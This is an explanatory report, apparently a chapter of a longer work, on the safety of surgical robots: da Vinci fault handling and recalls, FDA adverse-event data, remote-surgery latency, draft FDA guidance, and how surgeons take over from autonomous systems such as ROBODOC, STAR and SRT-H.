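A cart beside the operating table carries the da Vinci's four arms, which can hold three instruments and a camera. Intuitive designed the software so that the instruments precisely track the hand controls, according to *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026), an entry in the medical device recall database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Sensors measure the position of each hand control many times a second. The computer works out how far the control has moved, reduces that distance, filters out tremor, and calculates how each joint of the arm must turn to move the instrument's tip the same way. Motors turn the joints, and sensors on each joint show whether it has reached the right position.

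Scaling makes the instrument tip move less than the surgeon's hand. At a ratio of three to one, a hand movement of 3 cm moves the tip 1 cm, and unintended movements also shrink to a third. Hand tremor repeats roughly 8 to 12 times a second, faster than most deliberate movements, so a filter can weaken it without removing much of what the surgeon intends. Filtering causes a slight delay because the filter needs time to distinguish tremor from the start of a deliberate movement, and a stronger filter adds more delay.

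With scaling, the surgeon can run out of room to move their hands. At three to one, moving the instrument tip 6 cm takes 18 cm of hand movement. The surgeon might do this in three strokes of 6 cm, pressing a clutch pedal between strokes to move their hands back. The clutch disconnects the hand controls while the instruments stay where they are, much as lifting a computer mouse leaves the pointer in place. The system follows changes in hand position, so the instruments don't jump when the surgeon reconnects.

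An interlock sensor in the viewer lets the instruments move only while the surgeon's head is in place, so a surgeon who looks away to speak to a nurse can't move them by accident. But the sensor doesn't detect whether the viewer is showing a picture.

### What happens on a fault

Each joint of an arm has two position sensors, one for control and one to check the first. If their readings differ by more than a set amount, the controller stops the arm because it has no reliable position to work from. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, extracted error codes from reports sent to the FDA between 2000 and 2013. The table shows some of the most frequent codes.

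| Fault | Type | Times reported |
|---|---|---|
| The two position sensors on a joint disagree (nine codes) | Recoverable | 213 |
| Voltage driving a motor differs from the expected value | Non-recoverable | 31 |
| Too many failed messages on a digital link | Not given | 28 |
| A power supply voltage is out of range | Non-recoverable | 19 |
| A motor does not respond as expected | Recoverable | 14 |
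| An expected message does not arrive in time | Recoverable | 8 |

The team can clear a recoverable fault and continue, although it may return. A non-recoverable fault requires at least a restart. The surgeon can also press an emergency stop, which locks the arms and prevents the instruments from moving, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026).

Smaller faults may disable only one function. In August 2024, Intuitive sent notices about a failure in the motors that adjust the console, according to an FDA entry. The system displays a message that the viewer, headrest, armrest and pedal tray will stay where they are until a restart. An announced, partial loss like this would satisfy both Bainbridge and the IAEA, though the FDA notes that it may still delay or end the robotic procedure.

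When the arms stop, the team must first find out what each instrument is touching or holding. If the patient is stable, they can try to clear the fault or restart. If that fails, someone at the table opens any closed jaws by hand, withdraws the instruments and moves the cart away. The surgeon then finishes the operation by another method (conversion), either laparoscopy, using long hand-held instruments through the same small cuts, or open surgery, through a larger cut.

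### When holding still is dangerous

A motionless instrument is usually safer than one moving under a faulty controller. The patient is under anaesthesia and should hardly move, and most tissue can be left for a few minutes. But holding still only prevents damage from the robot's own movement. If the surgeon has just cut an artery, the patient keeps bleeding while the instrument that could close it stays locked. An instrument gripping tissue can pull on it as the patient breathes or the heart beats, and the team can't quickly wheel the robot away while its jaws are closed.

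*Citizen Petition* (2026), a request for the FDA to recall the da Vinci 5, the newest model, quotes a report of a robot shutting down during surgery. A surgeon was removing lymph nodes beside large pulsating vessels in the chest when a recorded voice warned of a shutdown. The screens went black and the arms froze with the instruments inside the patient. The robot restarted moments later, and the team completed the operation. In another report, the power failed while a needle driver was in the patient's abdominal wall.

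The safe state can also be incomplete, because an instrument can still burn tissue after the arms lock if it is delivering energy. One surgeon reported that an instrument kept delivering electrical energy for two or three seconds after the system shut down and he had lifted his foot from the pedal. Nobody was hurt, and Intuitive had not found a root cause.

The opposite fault, in which the arms keep moving when they should stop, led to a recall of 47 da Vinci 5 consoles. Intuitive notified hospitals on 30 December 2025 that outdated firmware could make one or both of the viewer's displays fail. The surgeon loses depth perception if one display fails and cannot see the surgical site if both do. According to the FDA, the system gives no error warning and the instruments remain active, so they could injure tissue or cause bleeding.

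The notice said that surgeons could halt the instruments by taking their head out of the viewer. A colleague at the table should then move the instruments to a safe place while watching a separate monitor, and the team could restart. Most people would probably look up when the picture vanished, which is the right response. But a surgeon who keeps looking into the dark viewer, waiting for the picture to return, can still move the instruments. A better interlock would also check that the viewer is showing a picture.

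### Fourteen years of adverse-event reports

The FDA keeps reports of suspected problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Alemzadeh and colleagues searched it for reports about surgical robots, used software to extract details from the written descriptions, and checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Over 1.74 million robotic procedures took place in the United States from 2007 to 2013 alone, and the great majority had no reported problem.

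Surgical teams interrupted the procedure in 1,104 cases. They restarted the system in 334, switched to a non-robotic technique in 780 and rescheduled the procedure in 270, sometimes doing more than one of these. The table gives the main types of malfunction, some of which overlap.

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Restarts | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 231 | 330 |
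| Loss or blurring of the picture | 275 | 18 | 0 | 53 | 145 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 31 | 93 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 3 | 38 |

System errors made up 5 per cent of the reports but 42 per cent of the conversions. Fewer than one in twenty system-error reports involved a reported injury or death, compared with about one in six reports of arcing. When the control system stopped the robot, the usual result was therefore a delay or a different operation. This supports having the robot hold still by default, although reports filed soon after surgery may not include harm from a longer anaesthetic or a larger wound.

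The 1,078 reports of unintended operation cover instruments that would not open, close or work at all, as well as arms that moved by themselves. Of these reports, 400 involved a broken part, such as a cable. The study's abstract gives the category's share of all reports as 8.6 per cent instead of 10.1.

Some arms have apparently moved without a command. During a heart bypass reported in 2008, an arm holding a device that steadies the beating heart moved for no known reason and damaged the left ventricle. In a case reported in 2012, an arm jumped and its forceps tore an artery in the chest. Both teams converted to open surgery. The arms should have held still, but they injured the patients before anything stopped them.

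Robotic heart, chest, head and neck operations had 52 reported deaths per 100,000 procedures between 2007 and 2013, compared with about 6 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Conversions were three times as common. These operations are riskier by any method, and their surgeons used the robot less often, so the difference doesn't show that the robot failed more. The death rate also depends on an estimated number of procedures, which Alemzadeh and colleagues obtained by subtracting the other specialties from the total.

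### What the reports cannot show

Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events to MAUDE, while surgeons and patients may report voluntarily. Manufacturers and distributors supplied about 98 per cent of the reports in the study, and the rest were voluntary. Most accounts of events in the operating room therefore came through the company whose product was involved.

Neither kind of report establishes a cause. Of the 86 death reports from 2000 to 2012 that Alemzadeh and colleagues read, nearly a third gave no information about why the patient died. Reporting habits also change. The overall rate rose from about 550 reports per 100,000 procedures between 2004 and 2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, after Intuitive changed how it reported broken instrument cables and the press began covering the safety of surgical robots. The rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed roughly level from 2007,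 at about 83 per 100,000 procedures.

Records from hospitals that count every operation give a better idea of how often the robot fails. Alemzadeh and colleagues list a 2008 study by Lavery and others, which found 34 critical failures in 8,240 robotic prostate removals at eleven institutions. Ten led to conversion and 24 to rescheduling. That is about 121 conversions per 100,000 operations, about four times the rate of 29 that the FDA reports give for gynaecology, urology and general surgery. The hospital study covered one type of operation and earlier machines, which may explain part of the gap, but under-reporting to the FDA probably contributes too.

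Reports also leave out problems the team solved easily. Lackman and Söderlund made the same complaint about nuclear incident files. A surgeon who notices a hesitant arm, clears the fault and finishes on time may never file a report, so the database can't show how often people successfully take over.

### Power loss and the recalls of 2025 and 2026

The February 2026 petition concerns power failures. It describes a search of MAUDE that found 50 reports received since the start of 2025 with the da Vinci 5's clearance number. At least 17 of these, and possibly 35, involved the power problem. These figures do not yield a failure rate, because not every report carries the right clearance number and the 3.1 million procedures in 2025 include all da Vinci models.

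In one reported case, the system faulted and shut down, and staff moved the patient to another operating room to try a different da Vinci. That failed too, and the patient went to another hospital. Other teams restarted the system several times before finishing by laparoscopy. According to the petition, a restart takes 2 to 30 minutes, though data are limited.

On the da Vinci 5, the equipment tower also contains the insufflator, which keeps the abdomen inflated with carbon dioxide so that the surgeon has room to work. According to the petition, a power failure in the tower could therefore take away the picture, control of the instruments and the working space at once. Similarly, when an alarm and a trip in a plant share one sensor, a failure of that sensor removes two layers of protection.

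Intuitive (2026) says power interruptions are unrelated to its robots and blames them on severe weather, generator tests and excessive demand. In December 2024 it sent hospitals a letter about handling these interruptions. The company says the letter reminded hospitals of existing instructions and identified no new hazard. According to the petition, the letter also acknowledged that fluctuations could damage circuit boards and prevent the system from starting. It recommended unplugging equipment daily, resetting circuit breakers, or buying an external backup supply. The petition calls for the protection to be built into the robot.

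Intuitive is right that a hospital's power supply can fail for reasons unrelated to the robot. But hospitals routinely test their generators, so a surgical robot should survive a brief interruption and restart quickly. In one reported case, an inspection after trouble with the room's power found that a control board had permanently failed. That supports the petition's main point, but the petition is an advocate's selection of 15 reports, and some of its claims go too far. It says that an arm may reposition itself inside the patient after a power loss, but the report it cites, as quoted in the petition, describes an endoscope that was upside down after a restart and mentions no arm movement.

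The petition asks for a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious category, which covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm. The FDA's February 2026 recall entries for the da Vinci are Class II and concern other faults, including the failing viewer displays.

The other involves 219 units across three da Vinci models. Screws that move instruments in and out of the body had failed, so in 2022 Intuitive introduced a test to find bent screws before they broke. But the test did not alert service technicians to whether an arm had passed or failed, so arms that failed stayed in use. In November 2025 the company told hospitals to stop using the affected systems, according to the FDA. As in Ohio, the equipment detected a problem but did not alert the people who needed to act on it.

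The surgeon's own controls can also fail. RegDataLab's *Z-1325-2025 Class II Ongoing* (2025), a copy of an FDA entry, describes 439 da Vinci 5 consoles on which a failed spring could leave a foot pedal pressed down. The system would then keep receiving a command after the surgeon had stopped giving it.

Restarting a robot can introduce new faults. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MONARCH Platform, Bronchoscopy* (2026) concerns Johnson & Johnson's robot for examining the lungs. If the software restarts after staff have set which side of the patient the robot is on, but before they load the instrument, it returns to the left-side setting. According to RecallCheck's *MONARCH Platform, Bronchoscopy* (2026), which reproduces the FDA's reason, an arm set up for the right side may then move unexpectedly towards the left and touch the patient. After one power failure on a da Vinci, the picture came back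 upside down and the surgeon could not control the arms until staff reseated the camera. The team therefore has to check the settings and picture before the surgeon takes control again.

According to the FDA entry on a 2024 notice about the Monarch's power cords, the robot's battery may take over to allow a safe shutdown, so battery power doesn't necessarily let the surgeon continue. Automated drug pumps can similarly either stop or continue in a simpler mode.

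### Operating from another city

In remote surgery the console is outside the operating room, sometimes on another continent, so the surgeon can't walk to the table and take over by hand.

Distance also adds delay. A command has to reach the robot, and the picture of the result has to come back. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond (ms), so a 2,800 km route takes about 28 ms for the round trip. Processing the video and passing through network equipment take additional time. During the delay, the instrument moves without the surgeon seeing it:

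unseen movement = speed of the tip × delay

An instrument tip moving at 20 mm a second travels 1 mm unseen during a 50 ms delay, 6 mm during a 300 ms delay, and 10 mm during a 500 ms delay. Surgeons can compensate by moving more slowly, or by making a small movement and waiting to see the result, which lengthens the operation. Stronger motion scaling also reduces how far the tip can travel during the delay.

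In 2014, Song Xu and colleagues used a da Vinci training simulator to measure how delay affects surgical performance. Sixteen medical students cut tissue and drove needles with delays from 0 to 1,000 ms, without knowing which delay they had. Errors rose with delay, and completion time and instrument movement rose roughly exponentially. Xu's team considered delays up to 200 ms ideal and 300 ms suitable. They thought 400 to 500 ms might be acceptable but tiring, and that surgery became very difficult at 800 ms. Experienced surgeons might cope better than students, but real surgery involves bleeding and a patient who can be harmed. The delay was also constant within each trial, while delay on a real network can vary, which makes it harder to adapt.

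The delay in the first operation across an ocean fell within these limits. In September 2001, Jacques Marescaux and colleagues in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, France, over a dedicated fibre link with a delay of about 155 ms. Another surgical team stayed with the patient. In Canada, Mehran Anvari operated from Hamilton on 21 patients in North Bay, about 400 km away, with delays of around 140 ms.

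In June 2025, Vipul Patel, a surgeon in Florida, remotely removed the prostate of a patient in Angola. Surgeons in China randomly assigned 72 patients to remote or local robotic surgery on the kidney or prostate in a trial published in *The BMJ* in 2026. Remote surgery met the trial's standard for being no less reliable than local surgery. The trial is much better evidence than a single demonstration, but about 36 remote operations are too few to establish the risk of a rare failure. Even if none lost connection, the true rate of lost connections could still be as high as 8 per cent.

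If the link fails, the computer beside the patient has to detect that commands have stopped arriving and hold the arms still. The da Vinci already treats a late message between its own parts as a fault, and messages sent over a public network can be lost in many more ways. When the link returns, the surgeon's hands will probably have moved, so the robot should wait for the surgeon to reconnect deliberately, as it does after the surgeon uses the clutch, instead of moving to match them.

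When the arms stop following the remote surgeon, a surgeon at the table must know the operation well enough to finish it and be able to take control without the link or the remote surgeon's agreement. Someone who can only remove the instruments can't stop serious bleeding. This requirement limits one of the main attractions of remote surgery, reaching hospitals without a specialist. A local general surgeon may be able to convert to open surgery and control the bleeding but not complete the delicate part of the operation.

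### The FDA's draft guidance of September 2026

In late September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before selling a robotically assisted surgical device. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the 50-page draft sets out criteria for system stability, latency, and control of instrument motion and position. It also covers the picture, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training.

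Latency is the delay between a command and its effect, and even a robot in the same room as the surgeon has some. Stability means that the arm settles at the commanded position without swinging back and forth around it. Latency can cause instability because a controller that reacts strongly to old measurements can keep correcting an error that no longer exists. Criteria for motion and position control are relevant to the oldest complaint in the adverse-event reports, which is that arms move without a command.

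The draft's recommendations appear to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an insurer's blog post. The draft covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes remote and autonomous robots, although the agency says some of the recommendations may be relevant to them and plans a workshop on them for December 2026. The latency criteria are therefore written for consoles in the same operating room, where delay is easiest to control.

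Industry and patient groups asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, make the draft consistent with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Limiting the cybersecurity requirements is easier to defend for a robot that works within one room than for one that takes commands over a network. If the FDA later extends the guidance to remote surgery, it would need stricter rules for the network connection.

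The questions about simulation matter for faults like those in the recalls because a manufacturer can't freeze the arms during real surgery to see how the team copes. It can run that test repeatedly on a simulator, including when the viewer is dark or an instrument is clamped on a bleeding vessel. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that guidance on surgical robots is among the FDA's priorities for the coming year.

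## Surgical robots that cut or sew to a plan

A da Vinci robot copies the surgeon's hand movements and has no plan of the operation. Other robots follow a plan, which the surgeon approves before the cutting starts. With some, the surgeon moves the tool and the robot pushes back at the edge of the planned cut. Others cut bone on their own while the surgeon watches, ready to stop them. Researchers have also built robots that sew and cut soft tissue, which is harder because bowel and blood vessels move and change shape during the operation.

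### A boundary that pushes back

Mako, made by the American company Stryker, is a robotic arm for knee and hip replacement. In a knee replacement, the surgeon must cut the ends of two bones so that the implants sit at the right angle. Software builds a model of the joint from a scan, and the surgeon uses the model to choose the implant's size and position. That choice sets a boundary around the bone to remove. The surgeon then guides the saw at the end of the arm by hand. The arm moves freely inside the boundary and resists when the saw reaches the edge.

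Engineers call this an active constraint or a virtual fixture. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, class it as assistance, because the robot never takes control of the action. In its simplest form, the boundary behaves like a spring:

force = stiffness × distance past the boundary

Suppose the stiffness is 20 newtons per millimetre, an invented figure. If a surgeon pushes with 30 newtons, about the weight of a 3 kg bag, the tool stops 1.5 mm past the boundary. Pushing twice as hard takes it 3 mm past. The designer can allow for this by placing the boundary slightly inside the planned cut, making the spring stiffer, or having the saw switch off when it goes too far.

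A stiffer spring can make the tool shake. The controller measures the tool's position at intervals, perhaps 1,000 times a second, and holds the force steady in between. As the tool moves back towards the boundary, the force still matches a slightly deeper position, so it pushes a little too hard and can set the tool bouncing. The arm's own damping, which is its resistance to speed, has to absorb the extra energy:

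damping > stiffness × interval ÷ 2

With the figures above, the arm needs damping of more than 10 newtons for every metre per second of speed. Doubling the stiffness doubles the damping required, which makes the arm feel heavier everywhere, including where the surgeon should be able to move freely.

The surgeon can stop the cut at any moment by letting go of the trigger. But the robot can block a movement the surgeon wants to make. To cut outside the boundary, the surgeon has to change the plan or pick up an ordinary saw.

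### A precise cut in the wrong place

The boundary exists only in the computer's model, so the system has to match the model to the real bone, a step engineers call registration. The surgeon fixes trackers to the bones for a camera to follow, then touches a set of points on the bone with a probe. Software then finds the position in which the scanned model best fits those points.

If registration puts the bone 2 mm from its true position, the whole boundary moves by 2 mm. A surgeon pushing with 30 newtons could then cut 3.5 mm too deep on one side, while on the other side the arm would block a correct cut. The displacement caused by an angular error grows with distance from the centre of rotation, so an error of 2 degrees moves a point 50 mm away by about 1.7 mm.

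The arm would resist just as firmly at the wrong place, so the surgeon would feel nothing unusual. Knocking a tracker during the operation has the same effect. The surgeon can catch both faults by touching a known point with the probe and checking that the computer shows it in the right place. That check doesn't reveal a bad plan. If the surgeon chose the wrong angle for the implant, the robot helps to cut that angle accurately, and the first sign of the mistake may be a joint that is too tight or too loose when the surgeon tries the implant.

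In a randomised trial in Glasgow, published in 2016, surgeons using Mako for partial knee replacement placed the implants within 2 degrees of the plan more often than surgeons using ordinary instruments. The trial is good evidence that the boundary helps surgeons follow a plan, but patients' outcomes also depend on the plan itself. Bone suits this method because it keeps its shape between the scan and the operation. Attanasio and colleagues consider the problem solved for specific orthopaedic uses but not for soft tissue.

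### ROBODOC: the surgeon holds the stop button

ROBODOC, which first operated on a patient in California in 1992, mills bone without a hand on the tool. In a hip replacement, the surgeon opens the joint, fixes the thigh bone to the robot and registers the bone. The robot then mills a cavity for the implant's stem while the surgeon watches and can press a stop button. If a sensor detects that the bone has moved, the cutter stops, and the team has to register the bone again before continuing.

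An early American trial compared 65 ROBODOC operations with 62 done by hand. Surgeons broke the thigh bone in three of the manual operations and in none of the robotic ones, though the robotic operations took longer. In 2003, Matthias Honl and colleagues published a German trial that randomly assigned 154 patients to robotic or manual surgery and had more worrying results.

| Result | ROBODOC | By hand |
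|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 74 | 80 |
| Operations converted to manual after the system failed | 13 | – |
| Average operating time | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Average difference in leg length | 1.8 mm | 9.6 mm |
| Patients whose new hip dislocated | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Repeat surgery for dislocation or severe limping | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

The robot matched leg lengths better and set the implants straighter, as its designers had promised, but more of its patients dislocated a hip. The figure of 61 leaves out the 13 patients whose operations the surgeons finished by hand, which weakens the comparison because the groups are no longer the ones randomly assigned. But even if none of those 13 had a dislocation, the rate would be 11 in 74, or 15 per cent, against 4 per cent in the manual group.

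In all the repeat operations, surgeons found a torn tendon in the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the hip. The cutter may have damaged it, or the team may have strained it while making room for the robot. ROBODOC's successor, TSolution One, still can't tell one kind of tissue from another, so it could injure tissue that its plan leaves out even if it follows the plan to a fraction of a millimetre. According to *Beyond AI and robotics* (2024), a review of automation in spine surgery, the surgeon therefore has to move the soft tissue aside before the robot cuts.

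Surgeons must also remain able to do the job by hand, since nearly one operation in five was converted to manual surgery. The surgeons in this trial had that skill because manual hip replacement was their normal method, but a surgeon trained mainly by supervising a robot might lack it.

### Injured patients in the German courts

German hospitals used ROBODOC on thousands of patients from 1994. Many later complained of limping, pain or nerve damage, and some sued. The Frankfurt hospital that had introduced the robot to Germany had stopped using it by 2004.

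One case reached the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which ruled in June 2006. The patient had suffered nerve damage after a robotic hip replacement in 1995. The court held that doctors may use a new method, but must tell the patient that it is new and may carry unknown risks. Her doctors had not explained this properly, but she still lost because they had warned her about nerve damage, a known risk of hip replacement.

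The ruling gave later patients a right to a fuller explanation. It did little to settle who should pay when a robot cuts in the wrong place, because it was based on what the doctors had told the patient. To show that the robot caused an injury, a patient also has to rule out the ordinary risks of the operation, such as nerve damage and limping, which also occur after manual hip replacements.

### STAR: stitches in living bowel

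Bowel shifts when the patient breathes and stretches when the needle pulls on it, so a robot that sews it can't rely on an earlier scan and has to keep measuring its shape and position. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitches two ends of bowel together. If there is a gap between stitches, the bowel's contents can leak into the abdomen.

In 2016, Azad Shademan and colleagues reported that STAR had sewn the bowel back together in four live pigs during open surgery. The team put fluorescent markers on the tissue so a camera could track it, and software worked out where each stitch should go. According to *Beyond AI and robotics*, a surgeon approved the plan at the start and could correct it during the operation. The pigs recovered without complications over the following week. The team made small adjustments to roughly two stitches in five. The robot took between 35 and 57 minutes,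 while a surgeon did the same job by hand in 8 minutes.

Hamed Saeidi and colleagues repeated the operation in 2022 by laparoscopy, which leaves much less room for the tools. The robot generated more than one arrangement of stitches, and the operator chose one. The robot timed its stitches to the pig's breathing, and if the bowel had changed shape by more than a set amount, it prompted the operator to approve a new plan. In four live pigs it placed 86 stitches, about two-thirds of them correctly on the first attempt. In tests on artificial bowel, its stitches were more consistent than those of expert surgeons, whether the surgeons worked by hand or with a surgical robot.

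People still opened the abdomen, prepared the bowel and marked it. Medical Device Developments reports that Axel Krieger, whose team built the 2022 version of STAR, has compared it to a robot that drives along a mapped route. STAR's consistency is an advantage because surgeons vary. But a third of its stitches needed at least one correction, so it was far from ready to work unsupervised.

### SRT-H: eight gallbladders

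Krieger's group at Johns Hopkins University then built a robot that learned by copying people. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on part of a gallbladder removal. Before removing the gallbladder, the surgeon has to clip the duct and the artery that connect it to the body, then cut between the clips. Clipping or cutting the wrong tube can seriously injure the patient.

The software has two parts. The first turns camera images into a short instruction in words, such as an order to grab the gallbladder or to move the left gripper closer. The second turns the images and the instruction into movements of a research version of the da Vinci robot. A yes-or-no flag indicates whether the instruction is the next task or the correction of an error.

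To train it, people operated the robot on gallbladders from dead pigs. *ImitateCholec*, which describes the published data, reports more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 gallbladders, about 20 hours in all, or roughly four seconds per demonstration. It divides the clipping and cutting into 17 tasks. The operators deliberately put the robot into awkward situations, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how to recover.

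The team then ran the robot on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed all 17 tasks on each one without human intervention, correcting itself an average of about six times per gallbladder. Videos published with *SRT-H* (2025) show some of these corrections. In one, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once, and a new instruction redirects it to a single tube. The robot also worked when the team added red dye to imitate blood.

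"Without human intervention" has a narrow meaning here. According to ZME Science, people changed the robot's instruments and reloaded the clips when it signaled for them. The wrist cameras it relied on were too bulky for the small openings used in laparoscopy. Unlike the live pigs STAR operated on, a gallbladder from a dead animal doesn't bleed or move with breathing.

Eight successes out of eight are also too few to show that the robot rarely fails. If each of the 17 tasks succeeded 99 per cent of the time and the robot could not recover from a failure, it would complete 84 per cent of operations, and it would still complete eight in a row about one time in four. At 95 per cent confidence, the result rules out only failure rates above 31 per cent. The robot's recovery from its errors is the more convincing finding, because any robot has many chances to make errors during a long operation.

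### Living tissue and human assistants, 2026

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) applies this kind of learning in a living body. Its robot learned to remove an appendix with two instruments from demonstrations that people recorded with sensors on the instruments, rather than by driving the robot. *SurgVIL* (2026) explores using open-source videos of surgery as training material. Both approaches could supply far more examples than a laboratory can record on its own robot, including examples of unusual anatomy.

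Other research gives the robot the assistant's job. A surgeon sewing an open wound needs someone to keep the loose thread taut and out of the way. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) compares several learned methods for this task and describes it as feasible for a robot. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* sets up a comparison on artificial organs between the robot and human assistants at three levels of experience, all working with the same surgeon. Using the same surgeon makes it easier to attribute any difference to the assistant. Surgeons who sew with a robot assistant also stay in practice, which is harder to arrange when the robot does the sewing.

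None of this has reached patients on any scale. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review, cites a survey of AI used during robotic surgery in which almost all the work was preclinical. Most of it was done in simulation or on tissue outside the body, a few experiments used live pigs, and nobody had tested reinforcement learning on human patients.

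### Six levels, and 49 robots on the market

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed the autonomy scale that most writers use for surgical robots, modelled on the one for self-driving cars. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of it to the American market. Lee, Baker and colleagues reviewed 37,981 records and found 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023, including 15 older ones that gained new clearances in that time.

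| Level | Division of work | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's commands | Not used by Lee and colleagues |
| 1, assistance | The surgeon has continuous control, with guidance or support from the robot | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon starts a task and the robot carries it out | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan and the surgeon chooses or approves it | 3 |
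| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 were one that positions needles for prostate biopsies, one that harvests hair for transplants, and TSolution One. AquaBeam, at level 2, removes prostate tissue with a water jet after the surgeon completes a treatment map.

Only 19 of the 49 robots came with clinical test data, including all three at level 3 but only 13 of the 42 at level 1. Forty-four of the robots came through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lee and colleagues warn that a series of small changes, each equivalent to the last, could lead to a much more complex robot that nobody has examined as a new device.

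Papers disagree about which level a given robot belongs to. Lee and colleagues put the da Vinci at level 1, where Yang and colleagues would put it at 0. Lee and colleagues place robotic bone milling at level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* places it at level 4, along with laser eye surgery. Attanasio and colleagues distinguish automatic machines, which behave predictably and fail if conditions change too much, from autonomous ones, which can make a new plan. By this distinction, a robot milling a fixed shape in a clamped bone seems automatic, even if the surgeon does very little.

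A robot's autonomy level also indicates little about danger. Yang and colleagues write that a level 3 surgical robot can perform a task without close oversight, but a surgeon using TSolution One, a level 3 robot, is supposed to watch both the monitor and the cutter. Robotic hair harvesting is also level 3, though a mistake there matters much less. Lee and colleagues accept that risk depends on the procedure. For judging a surgeon's authority, it is more useful to know what the robot can damage before the surgeon can stop it than to know its level.

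### Taking over part-way

The surgeon first has to stop the robot, then find out what it has done, and then continue by another method. Stopping is the quick part, but the tool keeps moving until the surgeon reacts, as it does during the delay in remote surgery. A cutter moving at 5 mm a second travels 2.5 mm if the surgeon reacts in half a second, and 10 mm if the surgeon takes two seconds to realise that something is wrong. This delay hardly arises with Mako, because the surgeon moves the tool by hand.

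What the surgeon does after a robot stops depends on the task. After ROBODOC stops, the bone stays in place, and the surgeon can finish the cavity with hand tools. A surgeon who stops STAR halfway round a bowel has to check every stitch so far, since one bad stitch can leak. If SRT-H stopped with one clip on the artery, the surgeon would need to see whether the clip was secure before touching anything. If something is bleeding, it may be wrong for the robot to hold still, as with a da Vinci that locks its arms.

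Kim and colleagues wanted their robot to be easy to steer, and ZME Science reports that people can override it by voice or touchscreen. Spoken corrections are natural in an operating room but slow, because a phrase like "move the left gripper closer to me" takes about two seconds to say. They are better suited to redirecting a gripper that has missed its target than to stopping blades that are closing on the wrong tube. To stop the blades, the surgeon needs a button or pedal that works at once.

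There is very little evidence on the total time. Honl's trial counted the conversions, but its average operating times don't show how long a changeover took. The experiments with STAR and SRT-H tested whether the robots could do the task, and the people watching knew the system well. A proper test would stop the robot without warning and measure how long surgeons who didn't build it took to stabilize the patient. It would also include errors that the robot didn't report, since noticing those may take longest.

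The SRT-H team is considering using uncertainty estimates to flag situations the robot may not handle correctly. A warning before an error would help more than a faster stop button. But the grid software in the 2021 competition often failed to predict its own failures in time, and a surgical robot would have to predict its own within seconds.

*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* suggests starting automation with the camera, because software can keep the instruments in view and return control smoothly when the surgeon wants it. A badly aimed camera doesn't cut tissue, though it is a nuisance and sometimes a hazard.

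### What the FDA counts as autonomous

The FDA's draft guidance of September 2026 excludes autonomous robots, as the agency's terminology has long done. According to Lee and colleagues, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015 to stress that the robots it clears have no autonomy and need the surgeon's continuous control. The agency's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* still describes such devices as a way for the surgeon to control and move instruments. That description does not fit TSolution One well, though the FDA cleared it in 2015.

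The agency's officials now speak more openly about autonomy. In the talk *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026), a deputy director of the FDA office for surgical devices, defines autonomous devices as ones that perform certain tasks or make decisions "with limited or no human intervention". Her examples include insulin pumps that adjust the dose and surgical robots with autonomous assistance. One cleared system uses machine learning to recognise the surgeon's instrument and moves the camera to keep the instrument centred in the picture.

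Agler lists benefits including greater consistency, less fatigue and access to care where there are no specialists. The first risk she lists is that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it. She also warns that clinicians may defer to a system that is wrong, and that less contact with the device may leave them less aware of the patient's condition. She proposes addressing such risks with measures including human factors testing, animal studies and clinical studies. Neither her slides nor the EU AI Act's rules on oversight give a minimum time for a person to react.

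Adding autonomy may also move a device into a higher risk class, which requires stricter approval. Yang and colleagues quote an industry survey in which stricter approval cost an average of $94 million, compared with $31 million for a 510(k) clearance. A company therefore has a reason to describe its robot as an assistant. At levels 4 and 5, the robot may also be practising medicine, which the FDA doesn't regulate. Yang and colleagues suggest that the FDA could certify the robot's design and the medical profession could license the robot, as it licenses surgeons.

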